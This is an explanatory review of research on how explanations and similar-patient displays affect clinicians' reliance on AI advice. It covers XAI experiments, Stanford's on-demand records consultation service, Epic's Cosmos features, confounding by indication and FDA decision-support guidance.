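The explanations in Du and colleagues' survey might have had no effect beyond that of the prediction. *Evaluating XAI* (Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) included a group that received advice without explanations. Dutch adults without diabetes imagined that they had type 1 diabetes and decided whether to take more or less insulin than usual before a meal. An invented system gave them advice based on factors such as the temperature, planned exercise and hours of sleep.

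Some participants saw a rule with the advice, such as the temperature above which the system would have advised something else. Others saw two past examples, one where the same advice had been right and one where the alternative had been right. The examples were earlier days in one person's life, so "similar" meant similar circumstances, not similar patients. The researchers wrote the examples themselves instead of retrieving them with a search.

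In the experiment on decisions, 45 people first practised on 18 situations and learned after each whether they had been right. The system was wrong in six of these situations. The participants then made 30 more decisions without feedback.

Participants followed the advice more often when it came with examples (p < 0.001) or rules (p = 0.049) than when it came alone. The result for rules depends on leaving out one participant who rarely followed the advice. Neither explanation significantly increased the number of correct decisions.

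Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that explanations persuade people to follow advice even when it is wrong. Their measure doesn't separate correct advice from wrong advice, but they reasonably infer this from a clear rise in how often people followed advice, without a clear rise in accuracy. Suppose an explanation makes people follow both correct and wrong advice 12 percentage points more often. If the system is right two times in three, their accuracy gains 8 points from the correct advice and loses 4 from the wrong advice. The net gain of 4 points would come purely from persuasion, and it would be hard to detect with 15 people in a group. The gain would shrink with a less accurate system, and if the system were wrong more than half the time, the explanation would lower accuracy.

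An experiment with another 45 people tested whether explanations helped them understand the system. Those who saw rules were better at identifying the fact that had decided the advice, but those who saw examples did no better than people who saw no explanation. Neither rules nor examples made people better at predicting what the system would advise next. How well people thought they understood the system was unrelated to how well they did on either test.

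### An experiment that favoured examples

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, got a more encouraging result for examples in two non-medical tasks. Half of their 26 participants used facts such as age, job and education to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The other half guessed a person's profession from a short biography. Each participant judged 16 cases alone and then judged them again with a model's help. The model showed feature contributions for half of the cases and the two most similar cases from its training data for the other half.

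The researchers chose the 16 cases so that the model was wrong on six, giving it an accuracy of 62.5%. Participants were right about 61% of the time on their own, about 63% with feature contributions and 71% with similar cases. They clearly outperformed both the model and their own unaided accuracy only when they saw similar cases. They also did better than they would have by copying the answers of those cases (63% on income and 60% on professions). In the Zurich skin experiment, by contrast, readers could have beaten their own average by copying the majority label.

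Adding up Chen and colleagues' counts for the two tasks shows where the advantage came from.

| Correct decisions | Feature contributions: alone, then with help | Similar cases: alone, then with help |
|---|---|---|
| Model right (130 decisions each) | 95, then 114 | 88, then 114 |
| Model wrong (78 decisions each) | 31, then 16 | 38, then 34 |

When the model was right, participants scored the same whether they saw feature contributions or similar cases. When it was wrong, they lost about half of their correct answers with feature contributions and almost none with similar cases.

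Chen and colleagues showed participants the true answer and the model's prediction for each similar case, so participants could see when the model had been wrong about those cases. The model's prediction for the current case was wrong in 78 decisions. In 23 of these, it had also been wrong about both similar cases, and participants got 20 of the 23 right. They got only 14 of the other 55 right. The model was never wrong about both similar cases when its prediction for the current case was correct.

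The researchers asked participants to think aloud, and used what they said to explain the results in terms of intuition, meaning the beliefs and rules of thumb that people bring to a decision. They describe three ways in which people came to overrule the model:

- They already had a strong view of the answer. One participant knew that some truck drivers earn well and ignored a prediction that this one did not.
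- They had a view about which features matter, and the explanation conflicted with it. With similar cases, they also asked whether the cases were really alike.
- They noticed a sign that the model was unreliable, such as two wrong predictions on similar cases.

Feature contributions interfered with participants' own judgment. Some read only the highlighted words in a biography, and several who had been right on their own deferred to the model because the chart seemed plausible or because they could not judge it. Similar cases let people form their own view first.

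The experiment was small, and some of its statistical results were borderline. Thinking aloud may also have made people study the examples more carefully than they otherwise would. Most participants had experience with machine learning, so they knew what a model's mistakes on similar cases might mean.

### Whether the result carries over to clinicians

Clinicians have more relevant knowledge than Chen and colleagues' participants, so they should find it easier to form their own view and spot a poor match. In the skin-diagnosis experiments in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Xu et al., 2026), experienced physicians resisted wrong AI advice better than lay people did. Knowledge helps less when the answer is a percentage. The practitioners who put the same woman's risk anywhere from 8% to 92% had no shared sense of the right answer to help them recognize a wrong prediction.

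The third route, noticing the model's mistakes, depends on what the display shows. Participants in Du and colleagues' experiment couldn't notice mistakes this way, because the same-outcome filter guaranteed agreement and the display left out the model's prediction for the similar woman. Chen and colleagues raise the same problem with an earlier experiment by Wang and Yin, who showed only examples that the model had classified correctly and found no advantage for examples over feature contributions. A hospital could easily run its model on each similar patient and show the prediction next to the outcome.

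Mistakes are harder to interpret in a prognosis, however. Suppose a patient's true risk is 30% and the model correctly calls her low risk. If her two nearest neighbours have the same risk, there is a 9% chance that both had the bad outcome, and a clinician would then see two apparent mistakes beside a sound prediction. This never happened in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Showing more neighbours would give fewer false alarms, but clinicians would have more to read.

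Clinicians may also fail to act on such evidence. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) describes experiments in which physicians struggled to learn from patient outcomes that contradicted an AI's suggestions. They saw only the AI's classifications and the outcomes, and nobody told them whether the AI had passed any tests, so they may have assumed it was reliable. On a ward, doctors can also examine the patient, but they may make the same assumption about software their hospital has bought.

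Direct comparisons with clinicians are scarce. Many of the record-based evaluations that Gambetti and colleagues describe tested feature contributions, not similar patients. In an X-ray study by Prinster and colleagues, summarised in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), radiologists did better with explanations based on image features than with typical examples of each class. Typical examples are not the current patient's nearest neighbours, so the study doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues, but it doesn't support applying their result to medicine either.

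### Prescriptions that clinicians had to check

Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues (2023), in *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration*, tested explanations on 41 medical practitioners who often used clinical decision support. Trust is well calibrated if people trust a system when it is right and distrust it when it is wrong. The practitioners had to confirm or reject chemotherapy prescriptions. According to Lu, in *Clinical decision support*, they used a mock-up that resembled their usual software and showed the patient's profile, the AI's recommendation and an explanation. Some of the recommendations were wrong.

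Each practitioner saw four kinds of explanation: feature contributions for the patient, an overall account of how the model works, similar examples, and counterfactuals. They also saw recommendations without an explanation. According to the review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust* (Rosenbacke, 2024), the practitioners found examples and counterfactuals easier to understand than the other two kinds. They were also more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them recognise wrong recommendations.

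Ease of understanding is therefore a weak argument for using similar patients as explanations. A pharmacist can understand that an earlier patient tolerated a dose without learning whether the dose is right for the current patient.

Participants skipped long or repetitive explanations, and several said they would be reluctant to use the tool because some explanations took too much effort. In the same team's earlier interviews, physicians and pharmacists also skipped explanations that delayed the decision or seemed irrelevant, and some looked at explanations only to confirm what they already thought. A clinician who looks at similar patients only for confirmation will nearly always find one who fits, especially if the software shows ten.

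More recent evidence on clinicians is mixed. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot experiment with mostly nurses, participants reported less trust in incorrect AI recommendations but still accepted half of them. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice, but more when it was correct. The dermatologists were looking at images in their own specialty, while the nurses were reading short written cases. These results suggest that an explanation tested on one profession may work differently for another, though neither concerns similar patients.

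### Treatments given to similar patients in intensive care

A treatment decision may have no correct answer to compare with the clinician's choice. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) studied such decisions with 24 intensive care clinicians and four real patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The clinicians had to decide whether to change each patient's intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure).

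The AI sorts patients into 750 groups by their vital signs, laboratory values and other measurements, and counts everyone in a group as similar. It scores 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses for each group, based on past patients' survival. Each clinician assessed one patient without the AI, one with a written recommendation, one with a written recommendation and feature contributions, and one with a chart of alternative treatments. The chart ranked five options by the AI's score and used colour to show how often past clinicians had chosen each one for similar patients.

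| Display | Full agreement with the AI |
|---|---|
| No AI | 33% |
| Any of the three AI displays | About 42% |

Clinicians made 24 decisions with each display, so the gap between 33% and 42% is two decisions. They did not agree with the AI more often when they saw the chart than when they saw only the recommendation, although they rated the AI as more useful when it showed feature contributions. They also rated cases as harder with the chart than with no AI, by about one point on a seven-point scale. Every clinician saw the displays in the same order, with the chart last, so fatigue or practice may have affected the comparison.

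Some clinicians misread the chart as a record of what had happened to similar patients, but its scores were the model's estimates. One found it convincing to see the different outcomes of each decision "in a similar case", and another, who followed the top score, thought it meant those patients had done better. The chart did not show whether any particular patient lived or died. It also did not show whether the patients who received a treatment were sicker to begin with, so confounding by indication remains possible.

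Clinicians disagreed about the value of seeing what other clinicians had done. Some found it reassuring, and one changed a plan to restart vasopressors after seeing how few others had done so. Others worried that it would steer beginners towards common mistakes. "I'm highly suspect of what other people do," one said. Past clinicians' choices are a useful guide if they were usually right. Sivaraman and colleagues deliberately picked cases in which the AI disagreed with what most past clinicians had done, so the chart gave conflicting advice.

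Agreement rates don't capture much of what the clinicians did with the AI. Seven ignored it throughout, three accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole, and two always accepted at least part. The largest group, twelve clinicians, negotiated, which could mean taking the advice on fluids but rejecting the vasopressor, using the suggested dose, or waiting to see how the patient responded. Before deciding, eleven clinicians wanted more bedside information that a past patient's record can't supply, such as an ultrasound scan or the effect of raising the patient's legs.

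Weight of advice does not fit these decisions well either. It could describe a clinician who gives half the suggested fluid, but not one who gives fluid now and plans to start the vasopressor in two hours. Because nobody knows the best treatment for these four patients, the experiment can't show whether negotiating was wise or whether anyone over-relied on the AI.

### The effect of a time limit

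Clinicians in Toronto said that similar patients would be unhelpful when time is short. These clinical experiments did not test that, because they did not vary the time available. Sivaraman and colleagues' sessions, for instance, lasted 20 to 50 minutes and included four patients and an interview.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) varied time pressure, though its participants were not clinicians and saw no similar cases. Online participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a list of rules to their symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. It explained each recommendation by showing a single symptom that led to it. Some participants saw the advice before answering, and others had to give their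 own answer first.

The time pressure came from two clocks on the screen, one for the whole session and one counting down 60 seconds for each alien. Participants could go over the 60 seconds, but that clock then turned red.

In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without clocks. Over-reliance on advice shown first was 51% without clocks and 56% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Swaroop and colleagues noticed that people kept hurrying after the clock disappeared, so they ran a second experiment in which 316 people worked either with or without clocks for the whole 20 minutes. This time, people who saw the advice first followed bad advice significantly more often under time pressure (p = 0.008). They also answered faster than people who had to commit to an answer first, and were about as accurate.

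Asking people to answer before they see the advice is a common remedy for over-reliance, but it takes time. In the first experiment, people under time pressure took 56 seconds per alien when they answered first and 39 seconds when they saw the advice first. On a ward with 20 warnings a night, an extra 17 seconds per warning would add less than six minutes, though real patients take longer to assess than puzzles, so the delay might be longer too.

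It is hard to predict how time pressure would change doctors' use of similar patients. A rushed doctor might skip the records, as Naiseh and colleagues' participants skipped long explanations, and the records would then do little good or harm. She might instead glance at the outcome column, see three patients who got worse and follow the warning. That would increase over-reliance, particularly with a same-outcome filter, because reading the records is the only way to find out that the patients match poorly.

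None of these experiments showed clinicians similar patients under a time limit, so the claim that clinicians pressed for time find them unhelpful is untested. A direct test would give some clinicians 30 seconds per case and others three minutes, and show each group the prediction alone, with feature contributions or with similar patients. Each clinician would have to keep the same time limit throughout, since Swaroop and colleagues found that hurrying carries over to later cases. The cases would include wrong predictions, to measure how often clinicians followed them. If similar patients helped clinicians reject wrong predictions in three minutes but not in 30 seconds, the claim would be correct. If they made no difference even in three minutes, lack of time would not be the main problem.

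## Similar-patient tools in use and the outcomes they report

An obstetrician in Du and colleagues' survey wanted a comparison with a large group of similar patients, and some hospitals have tools that provide one. The software finds past patients like the current one, sorts them by the treatment they received and reports how each group fared. This is closer to the past treatments and results that some clinicians in Toronto wanted to see. But a badly chosen group is more dangerous than one badly chosen neighbour beside a risk score, because it can lead a doctor to the wrong drug and not just mislead her about the score.

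### A girl with lupus

The best-known early case involved no special software for finding similar patients. In *Evidence-Based Medicine in the EMR Era*, Frankovich, Longhurst and Sutherland (2011) describe admitting a 13-year-old girl with lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues. Her kidneys were leaking large amounts of protein, her pancreas was inflamed, and she had antibodies that make clots more likely. A clot could have caused organ failure or death, but anticoagulants, which prevent clots, would have increased the risk of procedures such as the kidney biopsy she needed.

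The doctors found no studies of children in her situation. In Stanford's own account of the case, Digitale (2011) reports that colleagues thought she probably didn't need anticoagulants but had little evidence for that view.

The team therefore turned to the records of 98 children with lupus whom their division had treated between October 2004 and July 2009. One clinician searched for words such as "thrombosis", "blood clot" and "pancreatitis" and read the sentences around each match to check that it was relevant. This took less than four hours. The relative risk in the table is the risk of a clot in children with the feature divided by the risk in those without it.

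| Children with lupus | Had a clot | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10 of 98 (10%) | |
| Heavy protein loss at any time | 8 of 36 (22%) | 7.8 (1.7 to 50) |
| Heavy protein loss for more than 60 days | 7 of 23 (30%) | 14.7 (3.3 to 96) |
| Pancreatitis | 5 of 8 (63%) | 11.8 (3.8 to 27) |
| Antibodies linked to clotting | 6 of 51 (12%) | 1.0 (0.3 to 3.7) |

The doctors gave the girl anticoagulants within 24 hours of admission. She had no clot and no complications from the drugs, though Frankovich and colleagues admit they may never know whether the decision was right.

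The search had a clear advantage over the ward screen because the doctors chose which features the earlier children had to share with the girl. But the groups were tiny, and five clots among eight children is compatible with a true risk anywhere from 24% to 91%. The published ratios are also hard to reproduce. Seven clots among 23 children, against three among the other 75, gives a ratio of about 7.6. The article reports 14.7, about twice as high, and the doctors don't explain the difference.

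The records showed how often such children had clots, but not whether anticoagulants prevented the clots or how often the drugs caused bleeding. For that, the doctors had to rely on general medical knowledge. The figure for antibodies was reassuring, but the antibodies may have looked harmless because the hospital gave every patient who had them aspirin, which reduces clotting.

### From a green button to a consultation service

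In 2014 Longhurst, Robert Harrington and Nigam Shah proposed in *Health Affairs* that every record system should have a "green button" for such questions. In Shah's later summary of the project (2019), a doctor would start from a specific case and get a summary of similar patients, the treatments they commonly received and their outcomes. Gombar, Callahan and colleagues (2019), in *It is time to learn from patients like mine*, trace the first attempts at this approach to the 1970s.

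Stanford ended up building a service staffed by specialists instead of an automated button. Gombar and colleagues argue that software alone can't produce reliable answers from incomplete records. In their service, a physician trained in informatics discusses the question with the doctor who asked it, a data specialist finds the patients, and a data scientist compares their outcomes. The doctor then receives a written report that interprets the results and explains their limitations.

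One published request shows how much work it can take to define "similar". A doctor asked whether patients with a first, mildly raised level of free light chains go on to develop cancer. Free light chains are fragments of antibodies, and some blood cancers produce too many of them. The team defined "patients like mine" as adults with no history of blood cancer, a kappa chain result from 2.1 to 5.0 or a lambda chain result from 2.7 to 5.0, a normal ratio between the two, and no abnormal result on a related protein test within 30 days. They compared 760 such patients with 1,012 whose first results were normal. Those with raised levels were more likely to develop a blood cancer (p < 0.001), and this held after the team matched patients on age, sex, earlier diagnoses and treatments. The published summary doesn't give the number who developed cancer, which the doctor would need to decide how closely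 to follow a patient.

Gombar and colleagues say that finding the right group of patients can take several weeks at some hospitals, although doctors may have only days to decide. Their search engine does this step in under a second. *Delivering on-demand evidence via an informatics consultation service* (Callahan, Gombar and colleagues, 2019) reports that the Stanford team aimed to complete the whole consultation as quickly as a laboratory test that a hospital sends elsewhere. Such a test usually takes days, which would have been too slow for the girl with lupus and far too slow for the man on the ward.

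The service was open to Stanford's doctors as a research project from 2017 to 2019, according to Stanford Medicine (2021). Shah reports 150 consultations across all specialties, or only one or two a week. Gombar and colleagues estimated that a service answering 15 to 20 complex questions a week would cost about $600,000 a year, or about $550 per question, though the same budget comes to about $770 per question at 15 a week. At Stanford's actual volume, each answer would have cost several thousand dollars unless the team had been much smaller.

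Harrington told Stanford Medicine's *Data dealers* that the service is "for the times when we don't know the answers" and that it gives physicians more information to weigh but doesn't tell them what to do. *Using aggregate patient data at the bedside via an on-demand consultation service* (Callahan, Gombar and colleagues, 2021) reviews the first 100 requests and reports that the answers informed the care of individual patients, led to changes in hospital practice and prompted further research. These findings describe how doctors used the answers. To find out whether patients benefited, researchers would need to compare patients whose doctors received a report with patients whose doctors asked similar questions and got none.

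Shah also reported on 18 consultations that estimated the effect of a treatment. Of their findings, 13% to 22% were false discoveries, meaning apparent effects that aren't real. Results agreed 68% to 74% of the time across different sets of records and 79% of the time across different ways of matching patients. Changing how specialists matched the patients therefore changed the result about one time in five, and a doctor who saw only one version could not have noticed.

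*An informatics consult approach for generating clinical evidence for treatment decisions* applies the same idea to one clinical question and reports a survey in which most clinicians thought they should have access to such a service. The researchers suggest using it in the team meetings where specialists discuss difficult cases. The Stanford project led to a company, Atropos Health, which sells evidence from patient records on demand, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Launching eConsult Service for Community Physicians*.

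### Why treated patients can look worse

All these tools compare patients who received a treatment with patients who didn't. Doctors' reasons for choosing a treatment often affect the outcome too. This is called confounding by indication, and it can make a helpful drug look harmful.

A hospital might search its records for patients with the same infection, age and sex as the current patient and find 100, half of whom received a drug.

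| Invented patients | Died with the drug | Died without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 15 of 50 (30%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Severely ill | 14 of 40 (35%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Mildly ill | 1 of 10 (10%) | 5 of 40 (12.5%) |

Overall, the drug seems to kill people. Among the severely ill, however, fewer patients died with it than without it, and the same is true among the mildly ill. The totals point the other way because doctors gave the drug mostly to severely ill patients, who made up 40 of the 50 treated patients but only 10 of the 50 untreated ones. Each group's overall death rate mixes the rates of the severe and mild cases in different proportions:

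$$\text{treated: } 0.8 \times 35\% + 0.2 \times 10\% = 30\%$$

$$\text{untreated: } 0.2 \times 50\% + 0.8 \times 12.5\% = 20\%$$

If both groups had been half severe and half mild cases, with the same death rates within each severity level, 22.5% of patients would have died with the drug and about 31% without it.

The mistake is in the similarity measure, which compared only infection, age and sex, and so counted a mildly ill patient as similar to a severely ill one. If the current patient is severely ill, adding severity to the measure leaves 50 comparable patients, and the screen changes from "30% died with the drug, 20% without" to "35% died with the drug, 50% without". A doctor who followed the first screen would withhold the drug from a severely ill patient, who might need it most.

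A larger database would not remove the misleading 10-point difference. With 10,000 patients in the same proportions, the margin of error would be less than two points, so the wrong answer would look well established.

### What matching can and cannot repair

Researchers deal with this problem by comparing treated patients with untreated ones who were equally likely to receive the treatment. The likelihood is called the propensity score:

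$$e(x) = P(\text{treated} \mid x)$$

The software uses past patients to estimate e(x), where x is everything in the record from before the treatment decision. It then pairs each treated patient with an untreated one with a similar score. Gombar and colleagues list this among the methods Stanford uses.

In the invented example, severely ill patients have a score of 0.8 and mildly ill patients have a score of 0.2. Only ten severely ill patients went without the drug and only ten mildly ill patients received it, so the software can form 20 pairs and must discard the other 60 patients. On average, 4.5 of the 20 treated patients in these pairs would have died, compared with 6.25 of the 20 untreated patients, so the drug no longer looks harmful.

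Patients who match on propensity score may have little else in common. One might have a score of 0.8 because of very low blood pressure and another because of a weak immune system. Propensity matching balances the two groups overall, so it is poorly suited to choosing individual patients to show a clinician. A tool that reports group outcomes and also displays three example patients may therefore need two similarity measures.

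The software can match patients only on what their records contain. If nobody had recorded severity, all 100 patients would have a score of 0.5, the software could pair them in any order, and the result would again be 15 deaths with the drug and 10 without. Clinicians in Bristol said they notice things from the end of the bed that are never entered into the computer, and such impressions often decide who gets a treatment.

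Stanford's team used several checks for this, which Callahan and colleagues list. One is to test outcomes that the treatment can't affect, called negative controls. If patients who took a heart drug also had more ingrown toenails, then something other than the drug probably separated the two groups. Another is the E-value, which measures how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain a result away. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is

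$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR \times (RR - 1)}$$

After allowing for severity, untreated patients in the example were about 1.39 times as likely to die as treated ones, which gives an E-value of 2.1. If doctors tended to withhold the drug from frail patients, frailty could account for the whole apparent benefit if it were 2.1 times as common among the untreated and made death 2.1 times as likely. That is quite possible, since severe illness was four times as common in one group as in the other and raised the risk of death by a similar factor.

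In a 2024 essay for STAT, Saurabh Gombar, a leader of the Stanford project, points out that similar patients also have to be at the same decision point. A person may have uncontrolled blood pressure many times over the years. If a search counts every occasion, it mixes patients on their first drug with patients on their fourth, and the most intensive treatments will probably seem to work best while causing the most side effects.

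Similar-patient tools can also mislead doctors by leaving out relevant outcomes. In Gombar's main example, a patient's blood pressure is still high after six months on low-dose losartan. The record system finds 10,000 similar patients and shows that blood pressure and heart attack rates were lowest with hydrochlorothiazide, so the doctor adds it. A year later the patient has gout, which this type of drug makes more likely. Gombar blames the automatic definition of "similar", among other things, but a better definition might not have prevented this, because the screen reported only blood pressure and heart attacks. Doctors using such a tool need to know which outcomes it omits as well as which patients it includes.

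Gombar is the chief medical officer of Atropos Health, so he has a commercial interest in persuading hospitals that automated tools are risky. The errors he describes are nonetheless well known.

Requiring patients to share another feature removes one source of bias but leaves fewer patients to compare. Among the severely ill in the invented example, the death rate was 15 percentage points lower with the drug, but only ten patients had gone without it. The 95% interval runs from 49 points lower to 19 points higher, so the data are also consistent with the drug doing harm. With ten times as many patients, the interval would run from about 4 to 26 points lower, and the doctor could be fairly confident of a benefit if no unrecorded factor was responsible for the difference.

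A tool that shows only "35% against 50%" hides this uncertainty, which is another of Gombar's complaints. It could show the number of patients beside each percentage, which takes little space, and display "too few to tell" when the interval includes both a large benefit and a large harm.

### The asthma patients who seemed safe

Treatment can also make a dangerous condition look harmless. In the 1990s, researchers trained models on pneumonia records to help doctors decide which patients they could safely treat at home. One program learned a simple rule that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, which was so effective that fewer of them died. Rich Caruana's group described this episode in 2015, and it has become a standard warning about medical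 models. The same group had used similar cases to explain a pneumonia network in 1999.

The model correctly predicted what happens to asthma patients who receive the usual hospital care, but a doctor deciding whether to send one home needed to know what would happen without that care. Sending the patient home based on the prediction would have removed the care that made the prediction true.

Retrieving similar patients would not have corrected the model's error. A search for pneumonia patients with asthma would have returned people who mostly survived, consistent with the low risk score. Dropping asthma from the similarity measure would not have helped either, because the search would then have returned ordinary pneumonia patients, who face less danger at home than someone with asthma.

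But the neighbours' records contained the explanation. If the screen had included a treatment column, the doctor would have seen "intensive care from day 1" beside each survivor and might well have worked out why they did so well. A risk score doesn't show this. This is one of the better arguments for showing individual patients as well as totals, but it holds only if the display includes their treatment.

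### Tools inside the record system

Epic, which sells electronic record systems, is the company closest to giving ordinary doctors a green button. It had 42% of the American market for acute care hospitals in 2024, according to TechTarget. Its *Cosmos* database pools records from health systems that use its software and now covers 310 million patients.

Epic offers two similar-patient features that draw on Cosmos. Best Care Choices for My Patient shows a clinician who is considering several treatments how similar patients responded to each. Look-Alikes is for very rare conditions and unexplained illnesses. It connects the clinician with others who have treated someone with similar symptoms, to discuss the case.

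These features define similarity in ways that outsiders can't easily examine. Epic says that clinicians use "attributes from the patient in front of them", but its description omits which attributes are used, how close a match must be, and whether the comparison adjusts for the reasons doctors chose each treatment. A clinician looking at the invented drug's results would need to know all three. Epic chose high blood pressure, which is also the condition in Gombar's example, as the first condition for the pilot it announced in *‘Best Care’ Will Use Real-World Data from Cosmos for Clinical Decision Support* (2022). This is a sensible start because the condition is common and the decision can usually wait a few days, but clinics measure blood pressure in different ways, which makes their records harder to compare.

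Look-Alikes avoids some of these problems because it doesn't count outcomes. In an early description reported by WisPolitics, Epic vice president Jackie Gerhart said physicians would match a current patient with others who might have the same rare disease. A poor match would then waste one conversation between two doctors, who would probably soon discover that their patients were different. But a colleague's one memorable patient is still an anecdote, and it can sway a diagnosis as much as a similar patient the doctor remembers.

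Epic has also built the search into Art, its AI assistant for clinicians, which can use Cosmos to identify patients with similar conditions, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic unveils AI solutions for clinicians, patients and RCM*. An assistant that mentions similar patients in a sentence or two would address the objection about reading time, but it would give the clinician even less information for checking the match.

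Epic reports that 2,346 hospitals belong to organisations that take part in its Cosmos database, but this figure doesn't show how many clinicians open Best Care Choices or Look-Alikes. Epic also lists 286 publications that used Cosmos data, but these don't test whether the two features help doctors choose treatments. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published independent evaluation of either feature.

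Epic's older prediction tools suggest why its similar-patient features would be worth evaluating. TechTarget describes a study in the *Journal of General Internal Medicine* of the company's models for sepsis, deterioration on the ward and readmission. The researchers found that the models performed modestly in real hospitals, which could lead to false alarms and missed cases. They noted that hospitals used the models widely, although nobody had systematically evaluated them in practice before. The study didn't cover the similar-patient features, which may work better or worse.

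Researchers could evaluate Best Care Choices by running it on treatment questions that large randomised trials have already answered and counting how often it favours the same treatment as the trials. Frequent disagreement would suggest that its matching doesn't remove confounding by indication. Hospitals could then test the effect on care by turning the feature on in some clinics but not others and comparing patients' blood pressure and side effects a year later.

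### What US regulators require

In the United States, a similar-patient tool may count as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision support software from that category if it meets four conditions. The FDA explains how it interprets them in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that isn't legally binding and that replaced a 2022 version on January 6, 2026.

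| Condition for software to fall outside device rules | What it probably means for a similar-patient tool |
|---|---|
| It doesn't analyse medical images or signals | Searches for similar skin photographs or chest scans are devices |
| It works with medical information about the patient or from sources such as studies and guidelines | Unadjusted outcome counts from hospital records may not qualify |
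| It supports a clinician's decision without directing it | A list of treatment options can qualify, but tools for patients can't |
| It lets the clinician independently review the basis of its advice | The clinician must be able to see how the tool reached its result, and have time to do so |

The entry for hospital records is the least certain. FDA accepts information that others have independently verified as accurate and reliable and that omits nothing material. The invented drug comparison would fail that standard because it omitted severity, but the guidance doesn't discuss tools that count the outcomes of similar patients in hospital records. Gombar wrote in 2024 that the 2022 guidance made "patients like mine" tools count as devices.

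FDA's fourth condition, which concerns reviewing the basis for a recommendation, is meant to ensure that clinicians rely mainly on their own judgement. FDA recommends that developers state the tool's purpose and intended users, identify the information it needs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested it and whose data they used. The tool should also flag missing or unexpected values for the current patient. To avoid information overload, FDA asks developers to put the most relevant facts first and make the rest available on request, much as the Bristol clinicians proposed.

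One of FDA's examples comes close to similar-patient retrieval. The software tracks how many steps a patient with chronic lung disease walks each day and suggests follow-up options, such as a breathing test. It compares the patient's average with that of people in its database of similar age, disease severity and demographics, and it warns the clinician when days of data are missing. FDA treats this software as outside the device rules.

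In another example, software ranks treatments for depression using the results of clinical studies. FDA considers it a device because clinicians can't read the full studies and the software doesn't identify which ones best match the patient. By the same reasoning, software that shows only "10,000 similar patients" would probably be a device too, since the doctor can't tell who those patients were.

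Adding similar patients to a prediction may not satisfy the condition either. If a separate search finds them, they aren't the basis of the advice, so the developer would still have to explain the model that produced the risk estimate.

FDA doesn't consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. It also warns that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, increases when people must act urgently. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), from the American law firm Covington, explains that the 2022 version of the guidance placed the limit on time-critical software under the third condition, and that the agency's overall approach hasn't changed. Some critics of the 2022 version,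 including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that it imposed conditions without a clear legal basis.

The software that produces the warning about the man with pneumonia would be a device under this guidance. FDA's examples of devices include software that uses hourly oxygen and heart rate readings to alert clinicians that a patient is deteriorating. Listing patients A, B and C under the warning would not change that. Hospitals may still use such software, but its developer has to meet the requirements for a device.

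The FDA's view of urgent decisions closely resembles the Toronto clinicians' view of similar patients, and both are based on little evidence. The guidance cites a single 2004 conference paper for its claim that urgency increases automation bias, and Swaroop and colleagues' experiments with imaginary aliens only partly support that claim. Caution is reasonable for a regulator, because a tool that doctors can't check in time may harm patients before anyone has measured how often doctors follow its mistakes.
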